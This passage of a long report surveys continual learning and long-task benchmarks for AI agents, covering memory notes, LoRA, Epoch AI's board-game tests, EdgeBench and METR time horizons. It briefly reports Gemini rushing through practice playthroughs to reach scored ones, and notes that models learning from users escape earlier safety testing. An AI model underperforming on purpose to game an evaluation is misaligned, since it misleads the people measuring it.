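Picking the relevant notes is hard. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that Claude's memory often leads it to end an answer with something beside the point, such as how a question about fruit flies relates to the user's job search. Lessons can also interfere with each other, even when they are only text. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave a code-repairing agent a store of skills from several families of tasks. With the same stored skills, the agent's average performance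 was 0.713 when it could draw on all of them for every task, and 0.816 when it saw only those from the family it was working on. In a larger comparison of 27 task sequences, an agent with separate stores scored 0.063 higher than one with a single shared store and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so the shared store was slightly worse than no updates at all.

An agent could also keep its whole record in its context window instead of relying on notes. Patel sets out this argument in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If an employee takes six months to become useful, a long enough context window could hold those six months. At the rate GPT-5.5 read news in Goel and colleagues' forecasting benchmark, six months would take about 25 million tokens. The longest windows that Transformer mentions hold 1 to 2 million.

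Context windows may well grow, but Patel's stronger objection is that what a model learns in context benefits only that session. He estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that none of it improves the model, even though a model's real mistakes show up in use. He also thinks that compressing experience into weights helps people and machines generalise, while keeping a verbatim record doesn't.

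### Changing the weights safely

The most common compromise is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer freezes a large table of weights $W$ and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ has 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows, the adapter has about 65,000 weights to train instead of 16.8 million. A company could keep a separate adapter for every customer, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is in place it affects everything the model does, so the model can still lose abilities it had before.

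In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues reduce this overlap. Their model includes a memory layer, a huge table of small entries, and uses only a few of them for each token. When new text arrives, they train only the entries that the model uses unusually often on that text compared with ordinary text, and freeze everything else. When each method taught the model the same amount of new facts, training all the weights cut its score on a separate set of questions by 89%, LoRA by 71%, and the sparse method by 11%. The improvement is large, but remembering a fact is simpler than acquiring an editor's judgement.

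Networks that train for a long time also have the opposite problem, which is that they gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 by giving a network thousands of image-sorting tasks in a row. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the two-thousandth. A fresh network learns easily partly because its random starting weights offer a variety of features to build on, and long training uses that variety up. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting a little of it back:

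1. The network takes an ordinary training step.
2. The algorithm updates a running estimate of how useful each unit is. For unit $i$, with activity $h_i$ and outgoing weights $w_{ik}$, the estimate is $u_i \leftarrow \lambda u_i + (1-\lambda)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$, where $\lambda$ is just below 1. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer barely responds to it.
3. Among units old enough to judge, the algorithm picks a tiny fraction with the lowest estimates, perhaps one unit in hundreds of steps.
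4. It gives each of these units new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's answers stay almost the same until training finds a use for the unit.
5. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while.

With this change, the network kept learning new tasks well, but the experiment didn't test whether it still remembered the old ones. Continual backpropagation alone doesn't prevent forgetting, because ordinary training steps still alter the useful units. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton nonetheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. Nobody seems to have shown this in a language model of the size people use.

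Google's Titans design combines the two approaches. According to Transformer, it attaches a small memory network to a large frozen model, and the small network changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens.

Even a method that worked perfectly would make models harder to test and align. The 2025 keynote points out that many techniques for doing so assume a single model that doesn't change. If a company tests a model in May, those tests won't cover what the model has learned from its users by August. Transformer notes that some users would deliberately teach it to be racist.

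### A board game, thirty times over

Whatever the mechanism, an agent that learns on the job should get better with practice. Epoch AI tested this with Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so models' weak vision matters little. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the opening segment, which covers five in-game days. In Epoch AI's digital version, that segment has 21 scored objectives.

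The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), came out on 1 July. Agents received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the segment 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, and the instructions encouraged agents to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all three stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert had achieved. Newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

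Most of the damage came from fatigue. Each point removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Good players deal with hostile creatures and obstacles first, but the agents often went straight for the objective.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |

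These figures fit a deck of 24 cards that loses one card a round even without fatigue, because $24/(1+2.1)$ is 7.7 and $24/(1+0.6)$ is 15. If the agents had halved their fatigue, they would have had almost four more rounds a day, but they still hadn't learned to do this after 30 playthroughs.

The agents also made poor use of their practice. Players build a deck before they start, and the best decks may be able to score twice as much as the worst. There are 32 types of deck, counting only the main choices, but each agent used its most-used type in between half and all of its practice playthroughs. Gemini ended four practice playthroughs as fast as it could to get to the ones that counted.

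Epoch AI then wrote a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, agents achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives than without it. So writing bad notes was only part of the problem, because even good notes didn't make the agents play like an expert. (A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.)

#### How people did

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how Epoch AI recruited 15 people in July and August from its researchers' contacts, some of whom already knew the game. The players used a text interface built on the agents' game engine. Each had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted, but could stop early by naming the two scored playthroughs in advance. Players earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which was "better than AI" at the time, and another 25% for reaching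 15. Two people dropped out. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21.

Epoch AI measured human learning by comparing each person's last two playthroughs with their first two. This comparison may overstate how much people learned, because they knew the early playthroughs didn't count. But nothing in the transcripts suggested that anyone had deliberately wasted them.

#### The overpowered card

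GPT-6 Astra outperformed earlier models in September, achieving a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on Epoch AI's profile page for Benjamin Ou, one of the researchers behind the benchmark. It did this by using a single card to bypass much of the game's travel and fatigue. Earlier models had played the same card but had not identified how powerful it was.

Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure all-round learning rather than whether a model could find one trick. It accepts that the approach was legitimate, and the best human player had used the card too. An employer, though, might value a worker who spots a shortcut nobody else has noticed. The perfect scores don't show whether Astra discovered the trick through practice or worked it out from the card's text. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without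 the card.

#### The audit, and a better measure

Epoch AI had also hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, to review the first version of the benchmark in July. The auditor praised the benchmark as a game but thought it was a weaker test of continual learning because it didn't bring out what the models could do. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditor suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs.

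Epoch AI declined the first two suggestions because it regards managing one's own notes as part of the ability. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs and dropped them when they made little difference. But when the harness compacted a model's record earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences amount to between two and three objectives, so a poor setting could lead to a score that considerably understates a model's ability.

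The auditor had also proposed running the agents without notes or compaction, to isolate what these contributed. That was impractical, since a single playthrough overflows the context several times. Epoch AI instead gave some agents only two playthroughs and told them to score as high as possible at once:

$$\text{learning score} = \text{best of last 2 playthroughs out of 10} \; - \; \text{best of 2 playthroughs with no practice}$$

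Both terms take the better of two attempts, so an agent can't gain just by having more chances to get lucky. In July, the models' learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives out of 21 from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. The sample sizes are small, usually five runs, and selecting the best setting favors Opus 5.5. Still, the models went from no gain to a clear gain on the same measure within a few months, and Epoch AI found that the more capable models also took better notes.

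### Twelve hours on one problem

A day after Epoch AI's discouraging report, ByteDance's Seed research group announced what looks like the opposite result. *EdgeBench* (2026) contains 134 tasks, including repairing software, forecasting battery health and proving theorems. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. On the tasks where Seed recorded the time human experts took, they averaged 57 hours per task. The agent can run its own tests without limit, and it can submit its work to a hidden judge that returns a score or a diagnosis.

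Averaged over all the tasks, the best score achieved by time $t$ closely follows a curve that Seed calls log-sigmoid:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ controls how abruptly the score rises. Seed's explanation is that every small success makes related ones easier to reach, so progress depends both on how much the agent has already achieved and on how much is left. If $x$ is the share of the ceiling reached so far, then

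$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta\, x(1-x),$$

which leads to the curve above. In practice, returns diminish. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when its time doubled from two hours to four, and only 3.2 when it doubled from six to twelve.

The fit is extremely close, with $R^2$ averaging 0.998, partly because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. Progress on a single task is much rougher. In one run that ByteDance Seed describes, GPT-5.5 tried to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, and together they raised it from 42.8 to 67.0.

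Seed also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It chose 18 tasks on which all the models started at a similar level and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The improvement grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Some of that growth must reflect skill rather than faster learning, because a better programmer gets more done in two hours even without learning anything.

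To check that agents were doing more than making lucky attempts, Seed gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour runs with nothing carried over. The continuous run averaged 43.0, and the best of the six separate runs averaged 36.1. Experience helped, but the continuous run also kept its half-finished files, so some of the gain may have come from saved work rather than lessons learned.

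Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took both tests, so the difference in results comes from the tests. On Seed's tasks, an agent works on one product all day and can save a good version, so later mistakes can't lower its score. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts over, and the agent keeps only its understanding of how to play. The agent also often learns from Seed's judge which part of its work is weak, but it gets no explanation when a day in Earthborne Rangers ends early.

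### Taking lessons to the next task

Most work falls between these two tests, with new tasks that resemble earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of such tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has unhelpful table names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so the agent also has to notice that some of what it knows is out of date.

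Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier questions and once without, and calculated the share of the possible improvement that memory brought:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history in its context and no special memory software. Its gain was 25.4%, about the same as raising an average score from 0.4 without memory to 0.55 with it on a task where the maximum is 1, which closes a quarter of the gap to the maximum. With a notepad instead of the full history, the same model gained 18.2%, and the most expensive memory system gained 8.6%. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. On a task about epidemiological studies they learned next to nothing, although human experts had confirmed that there was something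 to learn.

The models in that test date from early 2026. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer ones in November, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had 30 minutes for each of a series of related machine-learning problems, either continuing from the previous problem or starting afresh. Agents with experience found good solutions sooner, but fresh agents usually caught up. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and three of the five agents did slightly worse with experience than without. Thirty minutes may be enough to achieve most of the possible improvement on these problems, which would leave little room for experience to raise the final score.

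*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, comes closest to an office job. Professionals wrote 120 ladders of five assignments each, in which later assignments build on earlier ones and an agent must pass each to unlock the next. Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, completing 47.7% of assignments and all five steps of 23.3% of ladders. These figures are weak evidence about learning, though people often treat them as a measure of it. An agent that learned nothing but passed 75% of the assignments it reached would complete about 46% of assignments and 24% of ladders. Detecting learning would require giving the later assignments to an agent without the earlier experience.

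### Did 2026 solve it?

Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Amodei's claim has held up fairly well. In July, practice made no difference to how models played Earthborne Rangers, but by October it made a substantial difference, without any public breakthrough in how networks learn. Better models took better notes and used them better. The researcher Nathan Lambert expected this, arguing in a passage quoted by Transformer that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

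Douglas's forecast looks wrong with less than a month to go, at least for the systems the public can use. No leading company seems to have released a general model whose weights are updated from each user's work, and in November Qin and colleagues still found that experience didn't reliably lead to better final results. "Satisfying" is a loose standard, though, and a developer whose coding agent keeps good notes on a project might already be satisfied.

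Patel's standard was much stricter. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and channel as well as a human would. Replying to his essay, a co-writer of the *AI 2027* scenario gave the same odds for the end of 2028, expecting automated programmers to speed up the research. Current tests can't show which forecast is closer. The longest runs in *EdgeBench* lasted 72 hours, and the sequences that Asawa and colleagues built contain a few dozen questions each, so nobody has measured what an agent would learn in six months with the same employer.

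## What still limits agents on long and open-ended tasks?

A job that takes months gives an agent a great many chances to go wrong. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability $p$, that its errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the job. It then completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, and the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

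With $s = 0.5$, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can manage about 693. As long as errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps.

Sinha and colleagues used this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% about doubles the length of the jobs a model can finish, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. Scores on short questions would therefore seem to level off while the jobs the model could finish kept doubling in length.

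Real agents violate both of the formula's assumptions. A coding agent can run its tests, see a failure and fix it, so its errors aren't final. An agent that is 99% accurate per step and fixes 90% of its errors gets about as far as one that is 99.9% accurate and never checks its work.

Errors also cluster in certain jobs. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps in half of its jobs and on 5% in the other half, perhaps because those involve a program it doesn't understand. Over all its jobs, it would succeed half of the time at a length of about 57 steps, but 80% of the time only at a length of fewer than 10. The ratio between these lengths is almost six, whereas the formula gives about three for any fixed $p$. A wide gap between the two lengths is therefore a sign that some jobs are much harder for an agent than others of the same length.

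### Execution without planning

An agent can fail at a long job because it plans badly, lacks knowledge, or makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution errors by supplying the plan and the knowledge. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned many five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

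All but the smallest models almost always got the first sum right. But the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment, which had 32 billion weights, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones that were just as good at a single sum, so size made them more reliable at a task they could all do.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. Either the growing length of the text or the errors in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers. With only correct answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy dropped further when they put wrong answers into the history, and the drop grew as they added more. Models with over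 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse after seeing errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue the pattern of a text, and a long list of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier mistakes. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether all their earlier answers had been wrong or right. They didn't refer to those answers in their reasoning. Deleting old turns also helped the other models, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

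Reasoning also let models do more in one go. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add up four words at once, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. In September 2025, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 additions.

These scores are more than a year old, and an agent that can run code would write a short program to do the sums. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing how long runs go wrong than for the scores themselves. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a website. They consider success at the sums necessary but not sufficient for real work, where an agent has many possible actions and may find several good plans.

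### Measuring length in human time

Steps are easy to count in a list of sums but not in a software project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The team at METR timed people with relevant expertise, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

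METR finds that point by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. It may finish in ten minutes.

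| Model | Year | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Most of these estimates appear in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder), and the Mythos Preview figure comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

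METR's newest estimates, dated 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives that report's result for Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. METR originally estimated a doubling every 7 months. The estimated pace had already risen in early 2026, when METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones (*METR Time Horizons*).

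#### How precise the horizons are

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit was. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be distorted if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

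A 50% success rate is also too low for most uses, as Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the first horizon would be about three times as long as the second. It is about eleven times as long, so some of METR's tasks must have been much harder for the model than others of similar length. Extending the fitted curve to 95% success gives a horizon of about two minutes. METR didn't measure that figure, but it shows why a model with a long horizon at 50% success can still need constant supervision.

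#### What the tasks leave out

Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of METR's tasks. None involves working with or against other agents, few require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few punish mistakes. Lee adds that goals at work often change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did a task well.

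Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the horizons with records of real work at Google and OpenAI. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible instructions. Estimates in the style of METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of that difference comes from how the two sources time people. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and somebody who knows the particular project may be up to ten times as fast. An agent replacing such a person needs the same knowledge, so the comparison is reasonable for an employer, even if it sets a high standard for the model. Familiarity with the project still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

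### Complete pieces of professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from projects that professionals had already finished. More than 250 experts helped produce its 1,490 tasks, which cover 55 fields that people practise mainly on computers. Many of the original projects had taken days or weeks. In one task, the agent has to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out, combining the images and matching the colours. Most tasks require both typed commands and ordinary programs with windows and menus.

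In June 2026, almost every agent failed the exam's hardest tasks. The average pass rate on them was below 1% across the combinations of model and harness that Sun and colleagues tried. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex did best, but it passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest. It had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test that uses only typed commands.

The top headline score on the exam was 24.0% in June, and a figure of 59.3% circulated for GPT-6 Astra in September. That would be a very large gain in three months, but the two figures may come from different versions of the exam, which keeps growing and rotates its public tasks. OpenAI also reported that Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on AutomationBench, which is consistent with a large gain.

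Models have much more room to improve on GDPx, a newer test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. Its tasks come from eleven fields, with a default limit of eight hours per task. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in both finance and law. In the finance example, a fund is buying most of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent must find the facts in about 2,000 files. Some scores in security, biology and alignment understate what the models can do, because safety filters blocked part of the work.

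SemiAnalysis contrasts this with GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional tasks, which puts every detail the model needs into the prompt. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of work in healthcare and finance, notes that GDPval's graders considered 89% of its published tasks well specified. In *DAYJOB*, agents work from mixed records to produce items such as appeal letters and audit papers. Gathering the right information is a large part of many jobs, so a test that supplies it will overstate how well an agent could do those jobs.

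Even realistic tests don't include truly open-ended work. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because nobody could check the result objectively. They prefer to ask for a copy of an existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. This makes the scoring reliable, but the test doesn't measure whether an agent can decide what would make a good game.

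### Is the gap with open-ended work growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with a checkable result and how well it does on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

METR's November report contains similar results. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models did far better in software, where they were completing week-long tasks.

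A rejected paper shows how good an agent's research is at one date, so telling whether the research is improving takes results from at least two dates. A high bar for acceptance also hides improvement from hopeless to mediocre papers, because reviewers will reject both. By contrast, METR's tasks range in length from seconds to weeks, so almost any improvement in a model shows up in the results.

Naam provides the best evidence for a growing gap. From June to October, the length of tasks agents could do reliably inside OpenAI rose much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. But Naam compares recorded work with an extrapolation, so the result also depends on whether the extrapolation was right.

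Other figures from OpenAI show messy work improving quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the share of the company's research tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents also weren't consistently better at work that was easier to check. They completed an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but 43% of work on research infrastructure and only 25% of work on the software for running finished models. A program can test software far more easily than it can test a message to colleagues. The standard for success probably differed, though, because a slightly clumsy message still works and slightly broken software may not. OpenAI also found that work that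 looked complete could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

Jaffe and Sherburn's small experiment with hidden scores doesn't show a widening gap either. Hiding the score reduced efficiency by about the same proportion for Opus 4.5 and the much newer Opus 5.0.

#### A clear score is not always enough

Agents can also struggle when success is clearly defined. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used the speedrun to work out an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the results from July 2026.

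METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run on a project where people had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that didn't work. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The highest expenditure horizon, the budget above which people are better value than a model, was $3,300. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but many weren't very original.

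Agents therefore struggled to use a large budget to make further improvements, even with a perfect measure of success. These models are some months old, and Opus 5.5 has since outperformed human experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, which also have clear scores. This progress fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that a weakness is easier to remove when results can be checked, but it doesn't show that weaknesses without such a check will persist.

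### Length, memory and the missing signal

We can use OpenAI's figures to estimate roughly how much task length alone lowers the completion rate. If the two groups of tasks take three and six hours on average, and agents make errors at a steady rate, then agents that complete 46% of the three-hour tasks should complete $0.46^2$, or 21%, of the six-hour ones. They completed 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the agents completed 13%.

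So success falls as tasks get longer, but much more slowly than the formula at the start of this section implies. This is probably because many tasks contain an obstacle the agent can't get past, such as a decision it judges badly, while tasks without one can get longer with little effect on success. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents long tasks only when they looked suitable, which would raise the success rate for longer tasks. Even allowing for that, agents already failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so length can't be the main problem.

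Memory matters most when a job depends on more information than the context window can hold, or on facts that only the employer knows. It can greatly help a model that is otherwise good enough. Astra, for example, reached a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 because of its maker's memory features. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on professional work, such as giving an agent the relevant pages from those 2,000 files and checking whether it could then complete the deal. If it could, the zeros in finance would mostly reflect a failure to find and keep track of information. Sinha and colleagues' results show that a fuller record can also do harm if it contains the agent's old mistakes.

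The lack of a clear success signal is a problem in training as well as in use. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, observes that a reward based only on the final outcome becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on a 500-step task where any error is fatal. It would succeed in about 0.7% of its attempts. DeepSeek's method compares the attempts in a group with one another, so the model would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt failed. With 16 attempts per group, that would happen in about 90% of groups.

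Giving agents partial credit for unfinished tasks helps. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) scores 46 long tasks on a scale up to 1, so a model that gets halfway through a task receives some credit, though the task counts as solved only at 0.95 or above. But someone has to define in advance what counts as partial progress. That is possible when an agent has to reproduce a published experiment, and much harder when it has to decide which experiment would be worth doing.

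An agent that gets no feedback while it works can't tell when it has gone wrong. The earlier agent, which gets 99% of its steps right, might catch nine in ten of its errors in a program with good tests. It would then complete 693 steps half of the time. If it were writing a company's strategy and caught only one error in ten, it would complete 77 steps half of the time, even though the two jobs could be equally long and need the same memory. Much of the difficulty agents have with long tasks is therefore probably difficulty noticing mistakes. Better memory would not fix this, and noticing mistakes is hardest to train in work where nobody can write the test.

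## Which forecasts better, extending trends or counting missing capabilities?

Goel also wanted a list of missing capabilities because extending trend lines seemed a poor way to forecast. In the June 2025 post, written under the name shash42, Goel argues that AI progress comes in jumps rather than along a smooth exponential that people can extend. When researchers find out how to make a model learn something it couldn't learn before, scores on the relevant benchmark rise sharply within a short time. The size of one jump is little help in predicting the date of the next, because nobody can predict when researchers will work out how to teach a particular capability. Goel's alternative was to count down the capabilities still missing and estimate when to expect each.

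### Can many jumps make a smooth line?

Single benchmarks mostly behave as Goel describes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from the 2010s. Someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would start to improve rapidly after 2016.

The case for trend lines is that a broad measure adds up many such jumps. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and that each adds the same amount to the measure. Over $T$ years, the typical error in a forecast of the total, as a share of that total, is

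$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda T}}$$

A four-year forecast is typically wrong by 50% if progress comes from one large breakthrough a year, but by 10% if it comes from 25 small ones a year. A trend line can therefore work well even if every advance is a surprise, as long as there are many advances and no single one dominates.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows both a steady trend and a break in it. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI and Anthropic each led the field after its own speed-up, so the industry's best score kept rising at a steady pace from 2024 on. But OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 was large enough to steepen the trend for the whole industry, and nobody could have predicted it from the earlier scores. One index that Epoch AI checked showed no speed-up. It was based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that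 companies hadn't directed their new reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

A forecaster also has to choose which part of a trend line to extend. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, but noted in 2025 that the pace since 2024 might be one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster figure. Starting from GPT-5's three-hour time horizon in August 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 11 hours in September 2026, while doubling every 3.5 months gives about 39. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, is roughly a working week. That is close to the faster forecast and is the best result for trend lines in recent years, but only for forecasters who trusted the six data points.

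Small samples also make it hard to tell a one-off jump from a lasting increase in pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart behind METR's estimate that Anthropic had nearly doubled its pace, and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace, also fitted quite well. The two readings lead to different forecasts because a one-off jump doesn't raise the rate of growth that follows it.

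A capability that seems out of reach to users may look to a developer like a small improvement on current models. Willison (2026) describes GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, as slightly better models that crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many harder programming problems became solvable.

Even the shape of a curve depends on the units, since any steadily rising curve becomes a straight line on some scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the scales behind these charts, compares the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. It adds that if the common measures share a flaw, their agreement about the 2024 acceleration is weaker confirmation than it seems.

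None of this explains why a trend should continue. In the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one side demands a reason to assume that models will keep succeeding at increasingly creative tasks, and argues that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. A defender of trends can reply that researchers have kept finding such ideas at a fairly regular rate. That is a reason to expect the next one, but a weaker reason if the remaining ideas are harder to find.

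### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

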